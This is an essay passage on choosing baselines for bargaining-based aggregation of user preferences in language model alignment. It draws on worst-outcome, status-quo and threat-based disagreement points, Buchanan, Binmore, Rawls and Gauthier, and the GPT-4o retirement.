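Some language model training also multiplies raw scores. *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model with the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own, a formula chosen partly because it falls to zero if either one does. But answer quality makes up only half of the user's score, and the rest depends on length and speed, so a useless answer can score above zero if it is short and quick.

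There is some evidence that people find the product fair, but it doesn't show whether they measure gains from the status quo or from the worst outcome. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise among three health proposals. When the product and the sum disagreed, people strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. In one scenario, a proposal would save three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per medical visit, and another would save each group 51 dollars. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, but the equal one has the higher product. The researchers allowed no benefit below 1 and gave 1 as the disagreement point, although their formula multiplies the benefits themselves and so measures from 0. A saving of 0 is what people would have if no proposal went ahead, but it's also just below the worst outcome on offer, so the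 experiment can't distinguish between the two starting points.

### One worst outcome for everyone, or one for each user

Garbled text is the worst response for both users in the drug-dose example, so the model could actually produce the disagreement point. Kaneko and Nakamura's origin is also a single state. Usually, though, the worst response differs between users. Without garbled text, user 1's worst outcome is a referral every time and user 2's is a full answer every time, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). No policy produces this, because every mixture of the two responses gives the users 10 points in total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the list of separate worst values the anti-utopia point and note that it need not be an available outcome.

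An unavailable baseline can't be what would happen if bargaining failed. Developers can still calculate gains from it, but they can't run it to show users what they are gaining.

A designer can choose a baseline that could actually occur by picking one response that is bad for everyone, such as a blank page. With many users, however, someone will probably prefer even that to another available response. If user 2 valued garbled text at 1 instead of −2, always answering in full would leave user 2 below a garbled-text baseline. It would then no longer be true that every policy gives every user a gain of at least zero.

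### A guaranteed share of the possible gain

The worst-outcome baseline also guarantees each user a minimum share under the Nash rule. Write g_i(π) for user i's gain, V_i(π) − d_i, and π* for the Nash solution, and suppose that every user gains something at π*. Now take any other feasible policy π and mix a small share t of it into π*. User i's gain becomes

g_i(π*) + t · (g_i(π) − g_i(π*)).

Since π* has the largest product of gains, it also has the largest sum of their logarithms, and mixing in π can't raise that sum. Its rate of change at t = 0 is therefore at most zero:

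Σ (g_i(π) − g_i(π*)) / g_i(π*) ≤ 0.

The sum runs over all n users, so

Σ g_i(π) / g_i(π*) ≤ n.

Mandal and Gan prove this inequality for raw values as a step toward a weaker theorem, which compares the Nash policy only with the policy that maximizes the smallest value.

Next, let π be user i's favorite policy, and call user i's gain from it M_i. If this policy leaves nobody below the baseline, no term in the sum is negative. User i's own term, M_i / g_i(π*), then can't exceed n, which means that

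g_i(π*) ≥ M_i / n.

So each user gets at least 1/n of their largest possible gain. The worst-outcome baseline always meets the condition, because no policy leaves anyone below their worst outcome. Higher baselines may not meet it, as the drug-dose example shows.

| Baseline | User 1: Nash gain, out of largest possible | User 2: Nash gain, out of largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
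| Uniform policy | 3.67 of 10 (37%) | 3.67 of 7.33 (50%) |
| Reference policy | 1.1 of 4 (27.5%) | 1.1 of 8.2 (13%) |
| Status quo | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 |

When the reference policy is the baseline, user 2 falls 1.8 points below it under user 1's favorite policy. The two terms in the sum are then 4/1.1 and −1.8/1.1, or about 3.6 and −1.6. They still add up to 2, but user 1's term can exceed 2 because user 2's is negative. As a result, user 1 gains only 1.1, less than half of the largest possible gain of 4. A baseline above the users' worst outcomes guarantees each user only 1/n of the largest gain that user could get without leaving anyone below the baseline. For the reference policy, that largest gain is 2.2 for each user, and 1.1 is half of it.

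With a million users, a guarantee of 1/n of the largest possible gain is negligible, but the guarantee is larger for users who agree. If m users have identical rewards, their m terms in the sum are equal, so each of them gets at least m/n of their largest possible gain. A single user who disagrees with everyone else can still get as little as 1/n. In an example from Mandal and Gan, all agents but one value the first of two actions at 1 and the second at a tiny amount. The remaining agent values the second action at the same tiny amount and the first at almost nothing. With ten agents, the Nash solution takes the first action about 90 percent of the time, so the remaining agent gets about a tenth of their best value.

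The guarantee depends more on the baseline than on the Nash rule. If no user's favorite policy leaves anyone below the baseline, an even lottery over the favorites gives each user at least 1/n of their largest gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes the smallest such fraction, so it does at least as well. The relative utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this fraction. If two users want full answers, a third wants referrals, and garbled text isn't an option, it selects full answers every time and leaves the third user at their worst outcome.

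Guaranteeing each user half of their largest possible gain also protects them less than it seems to. User 1 rates a referral 10 points above garbled text and could gain at most 20, so always referring would satisfy the guarantee for both users. So would any policy with up to 60 percent full answers. The guarantee protects a user less if they dread garbled text more.

### An outcome nobody would choose

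The main objection to this baseline is that garbled text affects the result even though neither user would ever pick it. It lowers the Nash solution from 50 percent full answers to 10 percent. If user 1 disliked it slightly more, at −12, the model would always refer. Whether a user should receive less because their worst outcome is worse is a question about entitlement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive, and would fall from 37.5 to 28.6 percent full answers if user 1 valued garbled text at −20.

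*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) recounts that Arrow objected to 0–1 scaling on similar grounds in 1951. Adding an option that changes someone's best or worst outcome can change how the rule ranks the other options.

Dhillon and Mertens accept this consequence. They argue that if preferences are the only evidence, a designer can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with other options. In the drug-dose example, user 1 is indifferent between a referral and an even chance of a full answer or garbled text. User 2 is indifferent between a full answer and a one-in-six chance of a referral, with garbled text otherwise. For user 1, a referral is therefore halfway between the best and worst responses, while for user 2, a full answer is almost as bad as garbled text. This suggests that user 2 cares more than user 1 about the choice between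 full answers and referrals, which would justify leaning toward referrals.

Some options are still irrelevant under their axioms. In Dhillon's version, an option can't affect the weights if everyone regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the other options. A response worth (4, 6) would be irrelevant because both users value it the same as a policy of 40 percent full answers and 60 percent referrals. Garbled text can affect the weights because it is worse for both users than any mixture of full answers and referrals.

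This is a good reason to let some bad outcomes count, but the result still depends heavily on which ones are available. Suppose the model can also give a full answer with tips for exceeding the safe dose. User 1 values it at 10.1, barely more than a plain full answer, and user 2 values it at −30. The disagreement point becomes (−10, −30), and the share of full answers in the Nash solution rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. The model never gives the tips, and both users value the original three responses as before, but user 2's preference for referrals now looks mild compared with their dislike of the tips.

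Critics also doubt that the worst outcome means the same thing to everyone. Fleurbaey and Zuber cite Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich person and a poor person facing gambles over one dollar, where 0–1 scaling treats the dollar as equally important to both. Defenders reply that it's fair to treat people's extremes as equal, even if people don't feel the same about them. With language models, 0–1 scaling gives a user whose rewards span a tenth of a point as much influence as one whose rewards span twenty points, though the narrow range may be mostly noise in the reward model. A completely indifferent user drops out of Dhillon's sum.

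### Limiting what counts as worst

One remedy is to consider only acceptable responses. This also means the designer doesn't have to rely on reward scores for extreme responses, where the scores are often unreliable. But whoever decides what is acceptable then largely decides the outcome. Excluding both garbled text and the overdose tips gives 50 percent full answers, excluding only the tips gives 10 percent, and excluding only garbled text gives 100 percent. User 2 might also argue that full answers about drug doses are unacceptable, which would leave nothing to bargain over.

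Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a version that needs no such judgment. It uses each party's worst outcome among those on the Pareto frontier. With two users, this is the outcome each gets when the other chooses the policy. This version automatically excludes garbled text but keeps the overdose tips, which are on the frontier because they are user 1's favorite response. The Nash solution is still 100 percent full answers.

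A limit on divergence from the reference policy also rules out the most extreme policies. With the earlier limit of 0.5, the Nash solution was about 46 percent full answers when gains were measured from each user's worst permitted outcome. However, the reference policy then helps determine how bad that outcome can be, so it still has some of the influence that this baseline was meant to remove.

The designer could instead fix each user's worst value once and keep it when new responses become available. *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems* (Conley, McLean and Wilkie, 1996) develops a formal framework that could support this. A reference function assigns each set of options a point from which to measure gains, and the paper's consistency conditions apply only to sets with the same reference point. A fixed baseline would stop the overdose tips from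 changing the result, but a new response could then leave a user below it. The original list would also keep affecting the outcome after the model's abilities had changed.

Fleurbaey and Zuber avoid the extremes by making everyone's utility function equally steep at a poverty line. They describe this as the limit of 0–1 scaling as the good and bad options move closer together. A language model has no poverty line, but a designer could divide each user's rewards by the gap between two ordinary responses that everyone ranks the same way, such as a polite correct answer and a rude one. Under the relative utilitarian rule, a user who barely minds rudeness would then get a very large weight on every other question.

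## Measuring gains from the status quo

People who already use a model tend to judge a new version against the old one. A status quo baseline uses the same comparison. It sets the disagreement value d_i to what the current arrangement is worth to user i, and no user may end up with less than d_i.

The best argument for this baseline is that people have made plans around the model's current behavior. A clinic may write its staff instructions around the way a model handles dose questions, and a programmer's scripts may depend on answers in a certain format. When the default changes, those plans lose value even if the new default would suit a newcomer just as well. Ordinary preference comparisons miss this loss because annotators judge two responses side by side and have nothing invested in either. Another argument concerns the developer's authority, since a change that leaves nobody worse off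 than they are now doesn't require the developer to overrule anyone or decide whose interests matter more.

### Starting from here

The economist James Buchanan made the best-known case for this approach, though he was writing about constitutions and property rights. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, he wrote "We start from here," arguing that any reform has to begin from the status quo, which is unique simply because it exists and its alternatives don't.

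Buchanan granted that almost everyone would prefer something different from existing institutions, and he wasn't praising them himself. But he asked who would have the right to impose an alternative. Suppose a person owns ten units of some resource, but an outside power can take five of them whenever it likes. Buchanan argued that this person never owned the ten units in any basic sense. He concluded that changes to basic rights need the agreement of the people who hold them.

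Buchanan meant actual agreement. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, explain that he wanted losers to receive real compensation, because an outside observer can't know what would satisfy them until they accept it. Peter Boettke, in a Liberty Matters online discussion of Buchanan's work (2013), describes a reformer's proposals as hypotheses that fail if they don't win a consensus. So a developer who calculates from reward models that every user gains has not yet met Buchanan's standard. The calculation is a guess about consent, and the developer could test it by offering users both versions of the model and seeing who switches.

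With millions of users, somebody will always object. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan asks only for changes that help "all or substantially all" members of a society. Munger and Vanberg add that he required unanimity for basic rules, not for every decision made under them. People can all agree to accept majority votes on everyday matters, since getting everyone's consent each time would take too much time and effort. Users might likewise agree to a procedure for updating a model without approving each update.

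Buchanan also expected the status quo to change, and he illustrated this with a numerical example. Two people, A and B, would have 10 and 2 units if they fought over everything. They agree to disarm, and the savings bring them to 15 and 7. Years later, B has grown stronger, and A thinks a fight would leave them with 6 each. A may then accept a move to 13 and 9, because the old terms no longer look safe.

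If 15 and 7 were the disagreement point and the total stayed at 22, no such move would be possible. A gives way only because of what would happen if the arrangement collapsed. With 6 and 6 as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would be 11 each, and A's concession goes halfway from 15 to 11. So in Buchanan's example, reform starts from the status quo, but the prospect of a breakdown affects how far it goes.

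The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the status quo for a different reason. In *Social Contract II* (1988), he puts the disagreement point at what people get while they are still bargaining. In one of his examples, managers and workers at a firm keep their inefficient working practices while they negotiate, so he measures gains from those practices rather than from the firm's closure. Binmore agrees with Buchanan that measuring from a lawless state of nature would be wrong, unless people could bind themselves in advance to carry out their threats.

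Reform moves this baseline. Once workers give up a privilege, they may be unable to get it back, and either side can then demand new terms. Binmore's solution is to move both sides along a straight line toward the agreed outcome, because such shifts leave the Nash solution unchanged, as shown earlier. A developer who releases an update in stages has the same problem. Suppose the deployed model is worth (6, 1.8) to the two users in the drug-dose example, and the agreed policy is worth (7.1, 2.9). If the first release brings user 1 to 7.1 but leaves user 2 at 1.8, a new Nash bargain from there gives (7.65, 2.35), so user 2 loses half of the promised gain.

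Binmore's argument gives weaker support for using the status quo as a standard of fairness. He writes that the Nash solution has "no merit as an ethical concept" and treats it as a prediction of what self-interested bargainers would do. In his account of fairness, *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he cites evidence that people call a division fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to a weight that depends on custom and context. He derives this rule for agreements that no outsider enforces. When an outsider does enforce the agreement, his theory leads to maximizing a weighted sum of gains, and the status quo doesn't affect which agreement is chosen because it only changes the sum by a constant.

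An AI developer can enforce any policy it chooses, which seems to favor the sum. But Binmore also warns that the argument for the sum fails if the enforcers have their own interests, as a company certainly does.

### What users would have otherwise

"Status quo" can mean several things for a model's users. The most obvious is the version they use today, which was worth (2, 8) in the drug-dose example. Before a launch, it could mean having no shared model, and people would look up doses or ask a pharmacist. It could also mean that they each have a separate model or use a rival company's product.

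*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who might build or buy one AI system to serve them both. If they can't agree on its policy, they may get separate systems that compete with each other. For a couple, this could mean disputes between two household robots, and for two countries, an arms race that leaves each less time to make its systems safe. Critch also points out that difficult bargaining makes this outcome more likely, which is a reason to keep the bargaining procedure simple.

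Separate models are hard to beat as a baseline when they are cheap. If both users in the drug-dose example could have their own model for free, each would get 10 points, and no shared policy could match that. Suppose instead that running a separate model costs each user the equivalent of c points. Together they would get 2(10 − c) points, so a shared model, which can provide 10 points in total, does better only if c is above 5. If the costs differ, with user 1 losing 7 points and user 2 losing 4, the disagreement point is (3, 6) and the Nash solution is (3.5, 6.5). User 2 gets more from the shared model because a separate model would cost user 2 less.

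*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats a variety of systems as the goal rather than a failure to agree. It argues that developers should align each system with standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, users would still bargain over what each kind of assistant may do, but they wouldn't need to settle on one policy for everybody.

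The value of a rival product depends on the market. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models companies that want to steer users' decisions, such as a drug manufacturer whose medical assistant favors its own products. Each company commits to a way of conversing, and each user then picks the company that serves them best. The paper compares AI models that treat each user differently with ones that treat everyone the same.

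They prove that, with personalization, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the companies know. This requires that each company's interests can be divided by user, and that some mix of the companies' interests in a given user comes close to that user's own. Without personalization, the same condition allows equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful. A company may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

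Collina and colleagues checked the condition on opinion survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. It held approximately, though less well for some groups, and the fit improved as they added companies. This is evidence about the model's assumptions, not about how companies actually compete, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't assume dissatisfied users have a good alternative.

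### Waiting and leaving

A user who dislikes the current model can keep using it while complaining, or can leave. Binmore separates these cases. In a wage dispute, the impasse point is what workers and owners get during a strike, and the exit point is what they get if the workers take other jobs and the talks end for good. Binmore argues that the disagreement point should be the impasse point, and that the exit point, also called the outside option, only sets a minimum on what each side will accept. Economists had usually used the exit point as the disagreement point.

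His reasoning uses Ariel Rubinstein's model of haggling. Adam and Eve take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let (a, b) be their payoffs if Adam proposes first and (a′, b′) if Eve does. Adam offers Eve just enough that she gains nothing by refusing and making her own proposal a round later, so b = δb′. By the same logic, a′ = δa. It follows that

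ab = δab′ = a′b′.

The two proposals give the same product of Adam's and Eve's gains. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the proposals converge on the point of the frontier where this product is largest, which is the Nash solution. The gains are measured from what Adam and Eve get while they are still bargaining.

Now suppose Eve can leave and receive e. If e is less than she would get by staying, Adam can ignore her threat to leave. If e is more, he has to offer her e, but he has no reason to offer more.

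For a model's users, the deployed version is the natural impasse point because it keeps running while people argue about its replacement. A rival product is an outside option. The table starts from a deployed model worth 6 to user 1 and 1.8 to user 2, then adds a rival that only user 2 would consider.

| Rival's value to user 2 | Nash result if the rival sets user 2's disagreement value | Nash result if the rival is an outside option |
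|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | (7.1, 2.9) | (7.1, 2.9) |
| 2.5 | (6.75, 3.25) | (7.1, 2.9) |
| 3.5 | (6.25, 3.75) | (6.5, 3.5) |

If the rival were worth 4.5 to user 2, no shared policy could keep user 2 without pushing user 1 below 6.

In Binmore's model, one person's leaving forces the other to leave too, but this isn't true of people who share a language model. If user 2 switches to a rival, user 1 still has the shared model, and the developer could then let it answer in full every time, so user 1 might be glad to see user 2 go. A threat to leave therefore puts pressure on the company, which would lose a customer, but not on the users with opposite tastes.

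Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the theory in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people took turns making offers to divide £7, and the sum shrank each time someone refused. One player could leave and take an outside option of £0, £2 or £4. If we ignore the small effect of delay, that player should get £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50 under a rule that gives both players their outside options and splits the rest equally. If the outside option only sets a minimum, the predictions are £3.50, £3.50 and £4. The agreements fit the second set better. An option of £2 made little difference to that player's share, while an option of £4 raised it to about £4.

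Later evidence is more mixed. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, although behavior tended to change in the predicted direction. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. In other experiments, some people accepted an equal split that left them with less than they would have had without a deal. These experiments study how people bargain over money, so they are much better evidence about whether the distinction is realistic than about what an absent user deserves.

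### When the current model is already efficient

In the drug-dose example, the status quo of (2, 8) is on the Pareto frontier, so individual rationality rules out every change. The same would be true of (0, 10), where user 1 would get nothing from the model and user 2 could still block even a small share of full answers. A lopsided model therefore becomes harder to change as its developer optimizes it more thoroughly.

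Munger and Vanberg distinguish two complaints about a voting rule that favors the status quo. The first is that the rule treats options unequally. Suppose five people vote under a two-thirds rule and three want a change. The status quo stays. If all five reversed their preferences, three would prefer the status quo, and it would stay again. The second complaint is that the rule treats people unequally, because anyone who likes the current arrangement can impose it on the rest.

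Defenders of the status quo baseline reply that critics need a measure of legitimacy that doesn't depend on agreement, and that Buchanan doubted anyone could supply one. This has some force, since people also dispute every other baseline. But keeping the current model is also a decision, and for an AI product the company made it alone. User 1 may never have agreed to a model that refers people to a doctor 80 percent of the time. If so, the claim that nobody has to be overruled depends on ignoring the company's decision to launch that model. The problem is more serious when the status quo grew out of coercion.

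A better reply is that users can trade across topics, as in the earlier two-prompt example. User 2 might accept full answers about drug doses in exchange for a change they value more on another topic, such as code. This removes the apparent veto, but only if the users have something to trade.

### Advantages that last

New capabilities can also end the deadlock, since they add something to divide. Suppose a better model raises the total in the drug-dose example from 10 to 14. The Nash solution measured from (2, 8) is then (4, 10). Each user gains 2 points, but user 2 is still 6 points ahead.

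The same thing happens to advantages that began with the reference policy. Measured from that policy, the Nash solution was (7.1, 2.9). If this becomes the next status quo and the total rises to 14, the new solution is (9.1, 4.9), and User 1's lead stays at 4.2 points. On a straight frontier with one-for-one trades, the Nash rule splits new gains equally, so the gap stays the same however often the users bargain again.

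Defenders can point out that the gap shrinks as a share of the total. User 1's share of the points falls from 71 percent to 65 percent after the improvement, and would fall to about 52 percent if the total reached 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead narrows the gap itself to 3.3, giving about (8.6, 5.4) when each user's best value is set at 14. The relative utilitarian rule without a floor gives user 1 all 14 points, because a high baseline increases the weight on user 1's rewards.

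This makes the first default unusually important, so users who expect later bargains to start from it have good reason to fight over it. Bargaining over a rule for future updates can reduce the stakes. Munger and Vanberg describe Buchanan's view that people find it easier to agree on long-lasting rules because they can't predict which side of later disputes they will be on. A user who doesn't know whether the next default will suit them has some reason to favor a rule that protects whoever is worse off. That reason is weaker for people whose tastes are stable and well known.

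Critch's main theorem shows that an agreement made in advance needn't fix each party's influence forever. When two parties have different beliefs, an efficient policy gives more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. Because this shift depends on predictive accuracy, it could widen an early advantage as easily as reduce it.

### Newcomers and changed tastes

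People who start using a model after its default was chosen had no part in the choice. Buchanan discusses the same problem for children who inherit a social contract. The children never promised to follow the existing rules, so he expects them to accept those rules only if they are about as well off as they could hope to be after a renegotiation. When too many people are worse off than that, the community must enforce its rules more strictly or revise them.

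A designer also has to choose a newcomer's baseline. Suppose user 3 has the same tastes as user 2 and arrives just before the improved model, with its total of 14, replaces the current one, which is worth 7.1 to user 1 and 2.9 to user 2. If user 3's baseline is the current model, also worth 2.9 to them, the Nash solution gives user 1 about 8.4 and the other two 5.6 each. If user 3's baseline is having no assistant, which they value at 0, user 1 gets 8.7 and the other two get 5.3 each. A newcomer with a lower baseline therefore has less influence on the result, and user 2 also gets less.

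Personalization would reduce these conflicts. Collina and colleagues prove that when companies can treat users differently, adding a new user, whatever their preferences, leaves the existing users' guarantees intact. When everyone gets the same model, one new user can break those guarantees.

Viktor Vanberg, another contributor to Liberty Matters, argues that members of a voluntary association keep a kind of veto because they can leave, whereas most people never chose to join their state. Chatbot subscribers can also leave, but a patient whose hospital uses the model is in a position closer to a citizen's.

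Preferences also change, and if the baseline is a policy, the designer can re-evaluate it using each user's current preferences. If user 2 came to want full answers as much as user 1 does, the old model would no longer be efficient, and both users would gain from a change. Keeping the old value of 8 for user 2 would protect a preference that user 2 no longer has.

But people may also adapt to what they have. Suppose user 1 gets used to referrals and now values them at 4 instead of 0. The current model is then worth 5.2 to user 1 instead of 2, and the unequal treatment looks milder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change too much and depend too much on context to serve as the target for a general assistant. This criticism applies especially to a status quo baseline, because the current model may have created the preferences that now make it look better.

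### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a dispute of this kind after it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users protested. Some said the change had disrupted their work, while others missed GPT-4o's warmer manner and described it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice before any later retirement.

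The protests are good evidence that some people felt worse off, but they don't show how many. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to speak up. Restoring the old model as an option protected those who wanted it without taking GPT-5 from anyone else, but OpenAI has to pay to keep running an extra model. Only paying subscribers got the old model back, which is what one would expect if the threat to cancel mattered, though the cost of serving free users could also explain it.

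On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. Under strict individual rationality, those users could have kept GPT-4o available indefinitely, but Buchanan's looser standard of "substantially all" would have allowed OpenAI to retire it.

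By Buchanan's reasoning about the ten units, subscribers never had a basic right to GPT-4o, since OpenAI could withdraw it at any time. But he also thought the status quo includes the expectations people use to make plans, and that predictability matters more than keeping everything the same. After Altman's promise, users had good reason to expect proper notice. The strongest complaint they could make in 2026 was that they got only about two weeks' notice.

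## Entitlement, threats and what each baseline assumes

A subscriber who can cancel has more power over a company than a free user does. A designer who bargains on users' behalf has to decide whether such power should affect the result. In real negotiations, a party usually gets better terms if it would suffer little from failed talks or could make the other side suffer a lot. This power enters the formulas through the disagreement point, so a designer who chooses a baseline also decides which kinds of power count.

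### When the parties choose their threats

Nash's first bargaining model took the disagreement point as given. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the model to cases where threats matter. Each of two parties first commits to a threat, an action it will take if they reach no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties receive the Nash solution measured from it. In equilibrium, neither party could get a better settlement by changing only its own threat.

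In the drug-dose example, the frontier trades one for one and user 1's Nash value is (10 + d1 − d2)/2. User 1 therefore wants threats that make d1 − d2 as large as possible, and user 2 wants threats that make it as small as possible. A threat helps the user who makes it whenever carrying it out would harm the other user more than the threatener.

Suppose the disagreement point is the reference policy, worth 6 points to user 1 and 1.8 to user 2, so that the solution is (7.1, 2.9). User 2 then threatens to disrupt the service, which would cost user 1 four points and user 2 one point. The threat moves the disagreement point to (2, 0.8) and the solution to (5.6, 4.4). User 2 gains 1.5 points without disrupting anything, and user 1 gets less than under the reference policy.

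*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) found the same effect in a small game. The paper is about cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate. Like the users of a language model, these agents never negotiate. In the game, one player chooses a row and the other a column. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
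| Row 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If the players act separately, they end up at row 2 and column 2, with 3 points each. This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only their own action. If the players bargain and measure their gains from this equilibrium, the solution is (4, 4). Column 3 is worse for both players than column 2, whatever the row player does, so it is useful to the column player only as a threat. Combined with row 2, that threat puts the disagreement point at (−3, 2). The bargaining solution then gives the column player 4.75 and the row player 2.5, which is less than the row player would get at the equilibrium without a bargain.

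Individual rationality promises that nobody ends up below the disagreement point, but this is little protection when another party can lower that point.

Nash (1950), in the RAND version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already outlined two ways to support a solution: a set of axioms and a model of the negotiation. Treutlein restates the 1953 axioms that concern threats. One is that a party can't benefit from losing some of its available threats. Another is that, for each party, there must be a way to limit both parties to a single threat each without improving that party's result. The first axiom is plausible as a description of power. As a standard of fairness, it implies that acquiring a new way to hurt others should never make someone worse off, which critics of threats deny.

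Nash's model also depends on commitment. Once talks have failed, the column player would rather choose column 2, so the threat works only if the row player believes that the column player is bound to carry it out. Treutlein doubts that people can always commit themselves this way, and adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, studied versions in which the parties alternate offers, including one without commitment. Their results matched the standard ones only under further assumptions, which they think the standard analysis makes implicitly. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two parties meet repeatedly. That condition may hold for a company and its largest customer,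 but not for millions of people who have never heard of one another.

### Luke, Matthew and the noise

Philosophers have argued about threats since Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, a lecture about two musicians in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each disturbs the other. Braithwaite wanted to find a fair way to divide the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives these payoffs:

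| Who plays | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Luke's least preferred outcome is both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers that to silence. Braithwaite used this outcome as the disagreement point and gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite first needs a common unit for the two men's utilities. A cautious strategy guarantees a player as much as he can secure by himself, while a restrictive strategy limits how much the other player can get. Braithwaite assumes that each man benefits equally from switching from the cautious strategy to the restrictive one while the other stays cautious. With the payoffs above, this makes one unit of Matthew's utility worth 1.2 units of Luke's.

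Braithwaite next treats relative advantage as a contest. Each man does best in it by playing, and when both play, Luke ends up 2/15 of a unit behind Matthew. Braithwaite keeps that gap and moves to the frontier, where the men take turns. If Matthew gets a share p of the evenings, Luke's value is 1 − p/2, and Matthew's, in Luke's units, is 1.2(2/9 + 7p/9). Setting Matthew's value 2/15 above Luke's gives p = 26/43.

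Suppes doubted the common unit because Braithwaite defends it almost entirely with geometrical arguments about symmetry, and Suppes wasn't sure these would mean much to two people deciding whether to accept an arbitrator's advice. The disagreement point also matters a great deal. Suppose the building had a rule that nobody may play unless both men agree, so that failing to make a deal means silence. Luke would then start 1/6 of a unit ahead, and keeping that lead on the frontier gives Matthew 17 evenings and Luke 26. This exactly reverses the split, although the men's tastes are the same. The Nash solution also changes, giving Matthew about 93 percent of the evenings when gains are measured from noise and 69 percent when they are measured from silence.

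### Rawls's objection

In the 1999 revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls rejects Braithwaite's approach. He assumes that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning. Such principles must therefore rank claims by relevant facts about people, regardless of their social position or their "capacity to intimidate and coerce". Dividing things according to threat advantage fails this test, so Rawls doesn't count it as a conception of justice.

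He illustrates the problem with a case where Luke is a violinist and Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays. Braithwaite's analysis would then let Matthew drum as often as he likes. So would any individually rational rule that used both men playing as the baseline for measuring gains, because that is already one of Matthew's best outcomes.

The trumpeter is arguably making a threat, but the drummer probably is not. When Luke plays, the trumpeter would rather stop and listen, which is worth 2/9 to him, than add to the noise, which is worth 1/9. If he keeps playing, he accepts a loss to put pressure on Luke. The drummer would drum whatever Luke did, and he gets even more evenings than the trumpeter. A designer who excluded only threats would leave Rawls's own example unsolved.

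Rawls objects more broadly that the example lacks a status quo "that is acceptable from a moral point of view", and that nobody can explain fairness by taking people's preferences and circumstances as given and applying bargaining theory to them. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage from the later *Justice as Fairness* in which Rawls adds that fair conditions for an agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

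This is persuasive about what a baseline shouldn't reflect, but it doesn't give the designer a value for d_i. In Rawls's own theory, people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their tastes or their place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a single person could in principle make this choice. Someone who doesn't know whether they are Luke or Matthew has nobody to bargain with, so Rawls replaces the bargain and doesn't supply a better baseline for it.

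### Gauthier's proviso and Barry's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier keeps the bargaining approach but tries to correct its starting point. He adds a proviso that people may not improve their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence, unless they must do so to avoid a loss of their own. Gains from breaking the proviso don't count when bargaining starts. Gauthier assumes that people whom others forced into a weak position have no reason to honor the resulting deal once the force is gone. He concludes that rational people would keep only agreements that started from an uncoerced position.

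The proviso deals well with plain extortion, such as the column player's threat in Treutlein's game. Its implications are less clear for the drummer, who makes Luke worse off but doesn't gain by doing so. What people would have in each other's absence also isn't always a usable baseline. Luke and Matthew could each play every evening if the other were absent, so each would start with a value of 1, which no division of the evenings can give them both. Users of a shared model have the same problem, as in the earlier case of free separate models.

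Treutlein suggests a baseline that excludes threats without assuming that any party is absent. It gives each party the best outcome it could secure if the others, alone or in groups, chose whichever of their own efficient strategies was worst for that party. The others may pursue their goals at that party's expense, but they may not choose an action when another would be better for all of them. Under this baseline, the drummer would probably keep his advantage because he drums for enjoyment.

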